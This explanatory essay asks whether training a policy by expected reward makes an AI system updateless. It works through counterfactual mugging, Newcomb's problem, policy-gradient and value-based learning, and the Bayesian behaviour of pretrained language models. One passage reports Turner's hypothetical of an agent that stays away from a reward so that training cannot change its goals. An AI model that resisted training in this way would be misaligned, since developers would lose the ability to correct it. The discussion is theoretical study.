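# Whether training a policy by its expected reward makes an AI system updateless

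## What it means to choose without updating, and how a policy is trained

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring. In most versions the agent *updates*, meaning that it revises its probabilities after observing something, and then takes the act with the best expected result by those revised probabilities. An *updateless* agent instead picks the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, and then does what that policy prescribes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history of observations. Usually both procedures lead to the same act. When they don't, the updateless agent can seem, at the moment of acting, to be choosing the worse option.

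Developers of machine-learning systems also select whole policies. In reinforcement learning, a family of training methods used for both game-playing programs and chatbots, an algorithm adjusts a policy to raise its average reward over many practice runs. Some writers conclude that this kind of training produces updateless agents, and others deny it on several grounds. The dispute has some practical importance because other parties may be able to predict an AI system unusually well. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an artificial agent dealing with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can forecast with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Decision theories conflict on what such an agent should do.

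### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of updating and updateless agents choosing differently is a thought experiment about Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the player would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

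Vladimir Nesov set out the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported much the same puzzle in 2007 and credited it to a man named Korff. Nesov rules out several ordinary reasons to pay. The player first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so they can't have signed a contract in advance to forfeit $1,000 if they refused Omega, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing. The offer will never be repeated, so paying can't help the player's reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so the player can't appeal to a parallel world where it landed the other way.

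The payoffs are the same whenever one looks at them. Only the probabilities change.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss | Value once the coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates gives tails a probability of 1, so it looks only at the last column and keeps its money. An agent that chooses beforehand, or *ex ante*, gives each side of the coin a probability of one half and prefers the policy of paying, by ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An agent can therefore endorse paying before the toss and refuse after it, even though its goals are the same. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common theories, would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them in advance, but they turn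 Omega down when the request comes.

People's intuitions about the case vary and depend on how it is framed. One commenter under Nesov's post asked readers to imagine that the coin lands heads and Omega apologises, saying it would have paid them $10,000 but predicted that they would refuse to pay on tails. Anyone hearing that would wish they had been the sort of person who pays. Another commenter thought this was irrelevant because the player has already lost the toss and the game won't be repeated. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people agree to pay once they imagine Omega as a regular part of the world that keeps making such offers. Training runs through its episodes many times, so it resembles that version more than Nesov's single encounter.

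### Choosing a whole policy

Five months after Nesov, on 13 August 2009, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also on LessWrong. The name "updateless decision theory", or UDT, came later. Dai asked the reader to take the place of an AI's decision program, which receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output (its decision). The world is a larger program that calls the decision program at various points, and a prediction of the agent is one more place where the decision program's output matters. Given an input, the decision program returns the output that makes the whole world-program run best, averaged over everything that program might do. It never discards the possibilities that the input has ruled out or rescales the probabilities of the rest.

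Dai works through counterfactual mugging with an AI that starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with $0 on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Both sides of the coin keep their original weight of one half in the sum, including the side on which Omega makes its request. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2010, makes the same point without the arithmetic. The player's decision affects what happens on both sides of the coin, so learning that it landed tails doesn't change the calculation.

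Strictly, Dai's 2009 version chose one output for the one input received. That leaves no guarantee that the outputs for different inputs will fit together, and in February 2010 Dai revised the theory to choose the entire mapping from inputs to outputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised version a compact statement. For every mapping f that the agent might implement, compute

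EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values that history. Take the mapping f* with the highest total, and on receiving input X return f*(X). The calculation comes before any input and does not depend on one. Soares and Fallenstein call this *policy selection*, and they trace the idea back to the philosopher David Gauthier, who was recommending the choice of global policies in 1994.

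The word "updateless" can mislead, because an updateless agent can still respond to what it sees. Its policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. Dai's post illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. Averaged over every order in which the balls could come out, the best-scoring function from past draws to predictions gives the fraction of red balls among those left, which is 0.5 at the start and 4/9 after one red. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same predictions. Dai adds that the AI need not derive this function. It could generate random functions from past draws to predictions, calculate each one's average score, and keep the best.

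An updateless agent won't necessarily pay everyone who tells it a story like Omega's, because its choice depends on the probabilities it starts from. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 10,000 × p dollars, so paying is ex ante optimal only while p is below about 0.33. A different starting distribution can reverse the answer, so anyone who claims that a trained system is updateless has to specify the system's starting distribution.

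An updateless agent sometimes refuses to pay when an agent that updates would pay. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can predict a wealthy AI agent, and who will release a computer virus only if confident that the agent will then pay $100 million to stop it from destroying $150 million. Once the virus is out, an agent that updates pays, because paying loses less than the virus would destroy. If the agent's policy is never to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and never releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein think this makes policy selection plainly better, because an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not the reverse. They grant that conditioning is usually the best policy.

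How to weigh an option is a separate question from when to weigh it, and the usual test for it is Newcomb's problem, devised by William Newcomb and introduced to philosophy by Robert Nozick in 1969. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take only the closed box, and nothing if it foresaw the player taking both. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), a player judges an act by what it causes. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) says that agents should causally promote good outcomes even when their acts indicate bad outcomes that they do not cause. The contents of the closed box are already settled, so the player takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than by taking one, whatever the closed box holds. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), a player judges an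 act by what it is evidence for, using the probability of each state of the world conditional on the act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the player takes one. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, a player judges an act by what follows if the player's decision procedure outputs it. The predictor's forecast tracks that same procedure, so the player again takes one box.

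A theorist can combine these ways of weighing with policy selection. Soares and Fallenstein note that an updateless version of CDT refuses to pay the blackmailer but still pays one who copied the agent's original code before the agent had any chance to commit itself, because nothing the agent does now can cause that copy to behave differently.

Some philosophers reject this line of argument because faring better is not the same as choosing rationally. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, and most of those who take both get $1,000. Schwarz still holds that taking both is rational, since it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. On a view like this, evidence that trained systems pay Omega would help us understand training but not what an agent ought to do.

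### How a policy is trained

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, describes an agent that repeatedly receives an observation, passes its current state to its policy, and takes the action the policy outputs. An *episode* is one run of this exchange from a starting situation to an end. A conversation with a chatbot is an episode whose length depends on what the user and the chatbot write. During an episode the agent collects *rewards*, numbers that score its actions, and their total is the *return*. (Murphy, like most of the field, also allows later rewards to count for less, but this matters little here.) Episodes can differ because the starting situation varies. In one of Murphy's examples, a video game randomly generates a new level from the same distribution each time play restarts. The *training distribution* gives the probability of each episode occurring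 during training.

The quantity that training is meant to raise is the *expected return*, J. Write τ for a complete episode, R(τ) for its return, and P(τ | π) for the probability of that episode when the agent follows policy π. Then

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ),

with the sum running over all possible episodes. P(τ | π) is itself a product: the probability of the starting situation, times the policy's probability for each action taken, times the environment's probability for each response. Set beside McAllister's formula for EU(f), J has the same shape, with episodes in place of world histories and return in place of utility. Murphy describes choosing a policy by J as an instance of maximising expected utility.

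In a simple example, a lamp lights up green or red, each half of the time, and the agent presses a left or a right button. On green, left earns 3 and right earns 1. On red, left earns 0 and right earns 2. An agent that always presses left has an expected return of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, and so does one that always presses right. An agent that presses left on green and right on red has an expected return of 2.5, the highest possible. An agent that updated on the colour and then pressed the button that earns more would make the same choices.

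The policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the many adjustable numbers inside it. Murphy separates the agent's internal state, which changes from moment to moment as observations arrive, from the policy's parameters, such as weights, which a learning algorithm changes more slowly. Developers normally fix the weights when training ends. The finished policy still responds to the colour of the lamp, but its rule for responding no longer changes. Three kinds of method for setting the weights are relevant below.

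*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly.

1. Run an episode, drawing each action at random with the policy's current probabilities.
2. Record the reward that followed each action.
3. Change the weights so that each sampled action becomes more likely in that situation, in proportion to the reward, and repeat.

Suppose a policy presses each button half the time on green, and a single weight controls how strongly it leans towards left. In the usual formulation, pressing left raises the weight by 3 × ½ and pressing right lowers it by 1 × ½, each scaled by a small step size. Pressing right therefore makes right more likely, even though it is the worse button. Over many episodes the weight still rises, by an average of 0.5 per green lamp before scaling, because left earns more. Practitioners commonly subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward in that situation, to make the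 updates less noisy. With a baseline of 2, pressing right scores −1 and becomes less likely, while the average change stays at 0.5.

*Value-based* learning starts by estimating what each action is worth.

1. Keep an estimate, called a Q-value, for each pair of situation and action.
2. After each action, move its estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the estimated worth of the best action available next.
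3. Act by taking the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random choice so that no option goes untried.

The lamp machine has no next situation, so only the immediate reward counts. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for left on green goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.57, and approaches 3. The estimate for right on green settles near 1, so the agent presses left on green. This calculation never uses the average over green and red lamps. Murphy reports that value-based learning can fail badly when a neural network approximates the estimates, whereas policy gradient methods provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, though often slowly.

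*Black-box selection* does not look inside the episode at all.

1. Take a number of complete policies.
2. Run each one on many episodes and average its returns.
3. Keep the policies with the higher averages, vary them at random, and start again.

On the lamp machine there are only four policies that never randomise, and running each for a thousand episodes would give average rewards near 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The method keeps or discards each policy as a whole, without identifying which action deserved the reward. Biological evolution works roughly this way, and so does Dai's random search for a good way to predict the urn.

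All of these methods can find the best policy for the lamp machine, and an agent that updated on the colour of the lamp would choose the same policy. In counterfactual mugging, however, the act that is best after tails belongs to a policy that does worse on average. J is an average taken before any observation, so the policy with the highest J is by definition ex ante optimal for the training distribution. The harder question is whether the policies that training actually produces by selecting on J do what an updateless agent would do with the training distribution as its starting probabilities, even where an updating agent with the same starting probabilities would act differently.

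## The case that trained policies are updateless

People who think that training produces updateless behaviour can argue for it from three premises.

1. Training favours policies with a higher expected return J.
2. J weights each episode by its probability in training, and nothing that the policy observes during an episode changes those weights.
3. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy with the highest average of this kind. The training distribution serves as the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it holds before observing anything, and reward serves as its utility.

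If the premises hold, training favours the policies that an updateless agent would pick with the training distribution as its prior and reward as its only goal.

The second premise is where black-box selection differs from an agent that updates. An agent that updates compares its options by a new average after every observation. A developer who uses black-box selection averages all of a policy's returns, including those from episodes in which the policy never faced the hard choice.

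The third premise needs care because an updateless agent and a training run arrive at their averages differently. The agent has to work out how probable each history of the world would be if it adopted a given policy, and theorists disagree about how to do this when the world contains predictions of the agent. A training run avoids this problem because the developer puts the policy into the environment and records what happens. The prior in training also has a different origin, since it consists of frequencies that the developers set, which the finished system may not know. Suppose that in half of the training episodes the box holds No-mega, who pays people who would refuse Omega. Refusing then earns $5,000 on average and paying Omega earns $2,475, so the updateless policy for that distribution is to refuse.

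No published paper seems to set out the whole argument. It circulates informally, mostly in forum posts and comments. An early version appears in the discussion of *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, a post by IAFF-User-111 (2015) on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, at first doubted that the decision theories would differ in this setting. If a policy affects the world only through the agent's actions, he wrote, then what the agent does after observing X matters only for what happens after X, so it makes no difference whether the agent updates. He then thought of an exception, an agent that forgets. As far as he knew, people trained such agents only by direct policy search, a search over complete policies. With independent episodes, he judged this to be "the same as UDT (not CDT)". IAFF-User-111 replied that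 the model in the post gave the probability of a whole trajectory given the policy, so it could also contain correlations between policy and world that do not run through the agent's actions. Christiano accepted that the theories would differ in a model of that sort.

An example shows why forgetting matters. An agent walks through two identical rooms and forgets the first before it enters the second. Each room has a red button and a blue one. Pressing blue both times earns 2, pressing red both times earns 1, and a mismatch earns nothing. The agent cannot tell the rooms apart, so one rule has to cover both. If the agent judges each press by what it causes and is confident that it presses red in the other room, it expects 1 from red and 0 from blue, so it presses red. A method that compares complete policies chooses always pressing blue, which scores 2, over always pressing red, which scores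 1.

### Counterfactual mugging under black-box selection

To train a system on counterfactual mugging, a developer has to supply a predictor. One simple design uses the policy itself. When the coin lands heads, the environment puts the tails request to the policy, samples its answer, and pays out $10,000 if the answer is to pay. A policy that pays with probability p will then receive the $10,000 with probability p as well. Half of the episodes are heads and half are tails, so

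J = 0.5 × 10,000p − 0.5 × 100p = 4,950p.

On average, a policy that always refuses to pay scores $0, one that pays half the time scores $2,475, and one that always pays scores $4,950. Black-box selection therefore favours policies that pay more often.

The argument depends on averaging reward over many episodes. If the developer scored each policy on a single episode, then half the time the coin would land tails, the policy that pays would finish $100 behind the policy that refuses, and the developer would discard it. Over ten episodes, one head earns the paying policy many times what it loses on nine tails, so it falls behind only if all ten coins land tails, which happens about once in a thousand comparisons.

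J is linear in p, so each extra percentage point of willingness to pay adds $49.50. A search that changes policies a little at a time therefore never has to pass through a worse policy to reach a better one. Black-box selection also doesn't require the policy to know anything about Omega, because policies that pay end up with more money on average. An agent that tried to learn Omega's rule from its own history would struggle, because on tails it pays and gets nothing, and on heads it receives money without having done anything.

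The argument depends on what the developer counts as an episode. If every training episode begins after the coin has landed tails, then J = −100p and selection favours refusing to pay. Refusing is also ex ante optimal for that training distribution, because heads never occurs in it. To predict whether a trained system will pay Omega, one has to know whether training included the heads cases with their proper weight.

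The result also depends on who computes the reward. Oesterheld (2019) points out that when an overseer calculates the reward, two decision theories guide the agent's behaviour, the one the agent uses to choose actions for the sake of reward and the one the overseer uses to calculate the expected utility of a chosen action. An overseer who grades only acts and ignores windfalls would record −100 on tails, when the policy hands over $100 for nothing, and 0 on heads, when the policy has done nothing to grade. Then J = −50p, so training teaches the policy to refuse, even though heads and tails occur at their proper rates. The average is still ex ante, but the rewards already reflect an updating agent's judgement.

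### Older results on judging whole agents

Black-box selection suits the argument well because it never divides a policy into parts. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether to assign credit to the parts or to the whole. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an online essay on how learners turn feedback into better strategies, discusses the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, which were programs made of many small rules. In Holland's version, the rules passed credit to one another for useful services, and some gained credit just by activating others that did the work. Kenneth de Jong and Stephen Smith instead evolved the entire rule set at once, so that the rules would "stand or fall together" on overall performance. Of the two methods, only de Jong and Smith's fits the argument without further assumptions. Most current methods assign credit more finely,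 and policy gradient methods in particular credit individual actions, which may lead to a different answer in counterfactual mugging.

In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, the economists Albert and Heiner (2001) study selection acting on whole agents. Their model randomly matches predictors with players of two types. One type takes its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utility, following what the paper calls the Backtracking Principle, and takes one box. The other ignores its predictability and takes both. Predictors can see which type they face. Albert and Heiner find that when predictors are accurate, the first type ends up far richer and evolution favours it.

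They also give a causal analysis showing that the result needs no strange assumptions about causation. A player's type exists before the predictor looks at it, and the same type later produces the choice. Someone who thinks one-boxing is irrational can accept this, because the payoff rewards a disposition the player already had before the boxes were filled.

This is decent support for the first two premises, since selection on average payoff does reward agents whose predictable behaviour benefits them. It is weaker support for updatelessness. An evidential agent, which updates on everything it sees, also takes one box and would do as well in this population as an updateless one. The standard Newcomb's problem doesn't distinguish between them, because the player learns nothing before choosing that would make an updating agent change its mind.

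Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, proves a related result for learning within a lifetime. He shows that a learner ends up following EDT if it follows the *law of effect*, which means repeating whatever actions were followed by high rewards in past problems of similar structure. Given a series of Newcomb problems with a reliable predictor, for example, the learner would find that taking one box had brought in far more on average than taking both, and would take one box from then on. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial but thinks the result is worth stating, partly because people find it surprising and partly because AI systems often use simple procedures like this one.

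For counterfactual mugging the result is the opposite, at least on the natural reading of "similar structure". Suppose the learner has met Omega many times and now sees tails. It looks up the occasions on which Omega asked for money and finds that it lost $100 when it paid and nothing when it refused, so it refuses, as EDT says it should. It would pay only if it instead compared all the episodes from its paying periods with all those from its refusing periods, heads included. The first set would average $4,950 and the second nothing. So a learner that repeats what has worked well behaves updatelessly if it evaluates policies, but updates if it evaluates acts in particular situations. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes the same split in a version of Newcomb's problem, where the policy with the highest expected reward takes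 one box, but a learner that estimates the value of each action and keeps exploring cannot settle on that policy.

### Behaving updatelessly and reasoning updatelessly

The argument can be used to support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that a trained policy's behaviour on its training episodes tends to match the ex ante optimum. The strong claim is that the system makes its decisions by updateless reasoning, comparing whole policies as Wei Dai's theory prescribes. The premises directly support only the weak claim, because black-box selection depends only on returns, and systems that work in quite different ways can earn the same returns.

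In the training set-up for counterfactual mugging described above, a lookup table with the entry "if Omega asks, pay" scores $4,950. So do a system with a general habit of granting requests from truthful strangers and a system that carries out Wei Dai's calculation.

A fourth system updates on all of its evidence and judges acts only by what they cause, but it still pays. It notices that the environment predicts its behavior by giving the policy the same request it would receive on tails. Each episode contains exactly one such request, which is part of the prediction on heads and real on tails. A system that can't tell which kind it has received should therefore give each a probability of one half. Agreeing to pay causes a payout of $10,000 if the request is part of the prediction and costs $100 if it is real, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as before.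 Several decision theorists have used similar reasoning to argue that a causal agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem. The reasoning works here only if the agent cares about the total for the episode and is unsure whether it is in a simulation. An observer who saw only the payments could not tell this system from an updateless one.

A defender of the strong claim can make the training more varied. Omega could ask for x dollars and offer y dollars, with both amounts changing between episodes. J is then ½(y − x)p for each pair of amounts, so the best policy pays when y is larger than x and refuses otherwise. Always paying loses money whenever x is larger, and a lookup table needs a new entry for every pair. If the developer adds problems with other stories and other kinds of predictor, training pushes a network of limited size towards some general procedure. That makes the strong claim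 more plausible than it would be for a system with one memorised answer. But it doesn't establish the claim, because "pay when y exceeds x" is itself a short rule, and the system that suspects it is in a simulation arrives at the same rule.

The weak claim is enough to predict what a system will do in training. The difference between the claims matters once a system meets a problem unlike any it trained on, because the four systems would then act differently.

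### Whether training maximises reward

One objection to the first premise comes from a broader dispute about whether systems trained by reward will come to seek reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and others have argued that trained policies often fail to maximise reward even on the episodes they trained on. Programs that learned to play video games still lose lives in them, and nobody thinks the strongest chess programs play perfectly. One reason is that the learning algorithm adjusts the policy only in response to episodes that took place. Suppose a strategy game has a glitch that awards a million points after a specific sequence of 300 moves. The policy with the highest J would use the glitch, but training can't reinforce that sequence unless the policy happens to play it, which it never will in a realistic amount of training.

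Turner also thinks that a capable agent could avoid some rewards. In his example, an agent long rewarded for reaching raspberries meets a maze with a much more rewarding blueberry inside. If it foresaw that eating the blueberry would change what it pursues, it could stay out of the maze and never receive the update. Critics answer that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the larger reward, and would probably go after it. Turner also argues that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success without producing creatures that aim at it.

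The evolutionary comparison bears mainly on the strong claim, which concerns what goes on inside the system. A policy can satisfy the weak claim without wanting reward or having any concept of it, for example by paying Omega out of habit. The first premise says only that when one policy gets more reward than another on the training episodes, this is a reason to expect training to move towards the one that gets more. Turner's examples show that training can stop far short of the best policy, and a defender of the argument can accept that as long as training still pushes towards policies that get more reward.

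How much the reply achieves depends on the problem. In counterfactual mugging, selection pressure favours paying whatever the starting policy, but it may be too weak to notice. A policy that pays one time in a thousand has a J of $4.95, against 0 for one that never pays. If the developer scores the first policy on a thousand episodes, it receives no payout in about 60% of trials. In about a quarter of all trials, it pays at least once and receives no payout, so it scores below the policy that never pays. The developer would need far longer trials, or a starting policy that pays more often, to reliably select the paying policy.

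In the two rooms with the red and blue buttons, training can move a policy in the wrong direction. A policy that presses blue with probability b has a J of 2b² + (1 − b)². This falls from 1 at b = 0 to 0.83 at b = 0.1 and 0.72 at b = 0.2, and it starts to rise only once b passes one third. If a search starts with b below one third and makes small changes, it will therefore keep the versions that press red more often, and it will end at always red, which gets half the reward of always blue. Each step raises J, in line with the first premise, but moves the policy away from the ex ante optimum.

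## The case that ordinary training cannot tell updating from not updating

In counterfactual mugging a predictor linked one decision to another, and in the two rooms forgetting did. Most training problems resemble the lamp machine and have no such link. Christiano's first remark on the subject was that updating should make no difference whenever a policy affects the world only through the agent's actions. A short proof confirms this, provided that the agent also remembers what it has seen and done. On such problems an updating agent and an updateless agent with the same prior earn the same average reward, so selecting on reward favors neither.

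### Splitting J by history

Suppose the agent acts once in each episode. Let w be everything about the episode outside the agent's control, and let P(w) be the frequency of w in training. The agent sees a history h with probability P(h | w), then takes action a with probability π(a | h). It earns reward R(w, a), which depends on the policy only through the action taken.

1. The expected return is J(π) = Σ P(w) · P(h | w) · π(a | h) · R(w, a), summed over every combination of w, h and a.
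2. Group the terms by history. J is then a sum of contributions C(h), one for each history, and C(h) contains only the terms in which the agent saw h.
3. Bayes' rule says that P(w) · P(h | w) = P(h) · P(w | h). Put this into C(h) and the contribution becomes C(h) = P(h) · Σ π(a | h) · V(a | h), summed over actions, where V(a | h) = Σ P(w | h) · R(w, a), summed over w.
4. The probabilities π(a | h) for one particular history appear in C(h) and in no other contribution. To maximise J, it is therefore enough to maximise each C(h) separately, by taking an action with the highest V(a | h).

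V(a | h) is the expected reward of action a according to an agent that has seen h and updated on it. An act's ex ante score differs from this updated score by the factor P(h), which is the same for every act available at h, so it doesn't change their ranking. The developer's average also includes episodes in which h never occurred, but what the policy does at h doesn't affect the reward in those episodes. So at every history that occurs in training, the ex ante optimal policy takes an act that an updating Bayesian would take.

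A coin example illustrates the proof numerically. Half of the coins in a training environment land heads 90% of the time, and the other half land heads 10% of the time. In each episode the environment picks a coin and tosses it twice without revealing its kind. After the first toss, the agent states a probability that the second will be heads. Its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up on the second toss. J is minus the average loss.

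| Two tosses | With a 90% coin | With a 10% coin | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Heads, tails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tails, tails | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Let q be the number the agent states after a head. This answer contributes 0.41 × log₂(1/q) + 0.09 × log₂(1/(1 − q)) to the average loss, which is smallest at q = 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. A Bayesian gets the same number by updating. The first head raises the probability of a 90% coin from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a tail, both methods give 0.18.

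Nobody in this training run has to compute a posterior. A random search like the one Dai suggested for the urn would end up close to the same predictor, which loses 0.68 bits per prediction on average. The best predictor that ignores the first toss always predicts 0.5 and loses a full bit. So a predictor that the developer selected before any toss, by its average loss over all tosses, learns to update.

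When the agent acts several times, its early actions affect what it sees later. A machine with two levers can replace the coins in the example. The safe lever always pays $0.55. The risky lever pays $1 either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal odds, and the agent has two pulls. Pulling the safe lever twice earns $1.10. The risky lever is worth only $0.50 on the first pull, but the agent learns from the result. After a win, the risky lever is worth $0.82 on the second pull, so the agent pulls it again. After a loss, the agent switches to the safe lever. This plan earns 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.55 = $1.185 on average. An agent that updates and looks ahead will follow this plan, which is also the policy with the highest J.

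The general argument works backwards from the last decision. The probability of reaching a history h is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's probabilities for its own earlier actions. If the agent remembers everything, h includes a record of those actions and occurs at most once per episode, so π(a | h) is not one of the factors. The policy's earlier choices therefore only scale h's contribution to expected reward, and they don't change which last action is best at h. Once the last actions are settled, the same argument applies to the second-to-last decision, and so on back to the start.

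The proof doesn't constrain what the policy does after histories that never occur, since they contribute zero to J whatever it does. In practice, the factor P(h) also matters for histories that are merely rare. An agent that updates has as much reason to choose well after a one-in-a-million history as after a common one, once it is there. But a mistake after the rare history lowers J by only a millionth of the reward the agent loses at the time, so training does little to correct it.

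Even if both kinds of agent earn equal reward, training may be more likely to produce one of them, because they may need different amounts of computation. Suppose an agent sees 20 binary observations and then picks one of two acts. There are 2²⁰ possible histories, about a million, and so 2 to the power of 2²⁰ possible policies. An updating agent only needs to compare the two acts at the history it faces, while an agent that literally ranked whole policies could never finish. A network of limited size therefore seems more likely to learn something like updating. But this is a weak argument against updateless reasoning, because an updateless agent that could tell the two conditions held would take the same shortcut.

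### Where the split fails

The proof rests on two assumptions, and an updating agent can depart from the ex ante optimum only when one of them is false.

The first assumption is that the policy affects rewards and observations only through the actions the agent takes in that episode. If the reward after one history depends on what the policy would do after another, step 4 fails, because π(a | h) then appears in more than one contribution. In counterfactual mugging, the payout after heads depends on the probability of paying after tails, but an agent that has updated on tails ignores that payout when it calculates expected reward.

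A small change does the same to the coin predictor. Suppose its loss is now the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if a head follows the first head and q² if a tail does. The best q is still 0.82. Now suppose that in episodes where the first toss lands tails, the environment works out the q that the policy *would* have stated after a head, and adds a penalty of 0.4q to the loss. The part of the average loss that depends on q is then ½ × (q − 0.82)² + ½ × 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 0.62. The ex ante optimal predictor now gives 62% after a head, although a second head follows 82% of the time. An agent that updates on the head gives 82%, because it knows the penalty doesn't apply to this episode.

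For updating and updateless agents to act differently, the dependence has to run between histories, so the ordinary Newcomb's problem doesn't separate them. The policy can also affect what the agent observes. In the blackmail case, a policy of refusing makes the virus less likely to be released, so P(h) depends on what the policy does at h. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that the failures of updating typically involve an agent dealing with a model of itself.

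The second assumption is that the agent remembers its own observations and actions. If it forgets, it may have to use the same rule for two decisions in one episode, as in the two-room example, where J contains the square of the probability of pressing blue. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that this repetition can make randomising optimal. Forgetting an observation does not affect the argument if the agent acts only once. A coin predictor that forgot the first toss would predict 0.5, as would a Bayesian with the same memory.

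These conditions are necessary for updating and updateless agents to choose differently, but they are not sufficient. If Omega rewarded people for an act they would choose anyway, the reward would depend on the policy, but both kinds of agent would still choose the same act. A network too small to give every history its own best answer will also depart from what a Bayesian would do, because it has to compromise between histories. Neither theory recommends those compromises to an agent that is free to choose at each history.

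### The loss that trains language models

Developers train a language model first by *pretraining*, in which the model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word. For every token the model incurs a log loss, the same one as in the coin example. Write c for a context (all the text so far), P(c) for how often it occurs in the training data, and π for the model's predictions. The average loss splits by context:

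L(π) = Σ P(c) · [H(c) + D(c)],

with the sum running over contexts. H(c) measures how unpredictable the next token is after c, and no model can reduce it. D(c) measures how far the model's prediction is from the true frequencies of next tokens after c, and is zero only when the two match. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error in much the same way, into a gap between the model and the best Bayesian predictor and a remainder that does not depend on the model and shrinks as the context grows.

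Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why matching those frequencies amounts to updating. Suppose that for each sequence the environment first draws a hidden task, such as a kind of coin, and then draws the tokens from that task. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is a mixture of all the tasks, weighted by their frequencies. After part of a sequence, it averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. The training data already reflect these probabilities, because 90% of the sequences that start with a head come from the 90% coin. A model that merely matches what follows a head will therefore give another head a probability of 0.82.

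A Bayesian predictor of this kind loses little by not knowing the task at the start. Ortega and colleagues give a standard bound, which says that its total excess loss over a predictor that knew the task is at most log₂(1/P(task)). With two equally likely kinds of coin, the bound is one bit, however long the sequence.

Pretraining satisfies the first of the two assumptions almost perfectly, because people have already written the text. The model's predictions don't change the next token in the document, and its loss on one document doesn't depend on what it would have predicted on another. The model also has the whole context in its input, up to a maximum length. So even though developers select the model for its average performance over all documents, the best model updates on the document it is given.

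This selection produces *in-context learning*, in which a trained model adjusts to information in its input while its weights stay fixed. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction in its context even if its training was not Bayesian updating over weights.

### Networks compared with ideal Bayesians

The proof describes the best policy, but training may not find it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls it an important question whether neural networks can approach the Bayesian solution. Researchers have tested this mostly on artificial tasks where they can calculate the Bayesian answer exactly.

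Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses from coins of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, an ideal predictor needs to remember only the number of heads and tails so far. After n heads in t tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 2). When they plotted the network's memory states, they found a grid much like the grid of head and tail counts. This suggests that the network learned to track those counts, but the evidence is a single plot of one network.

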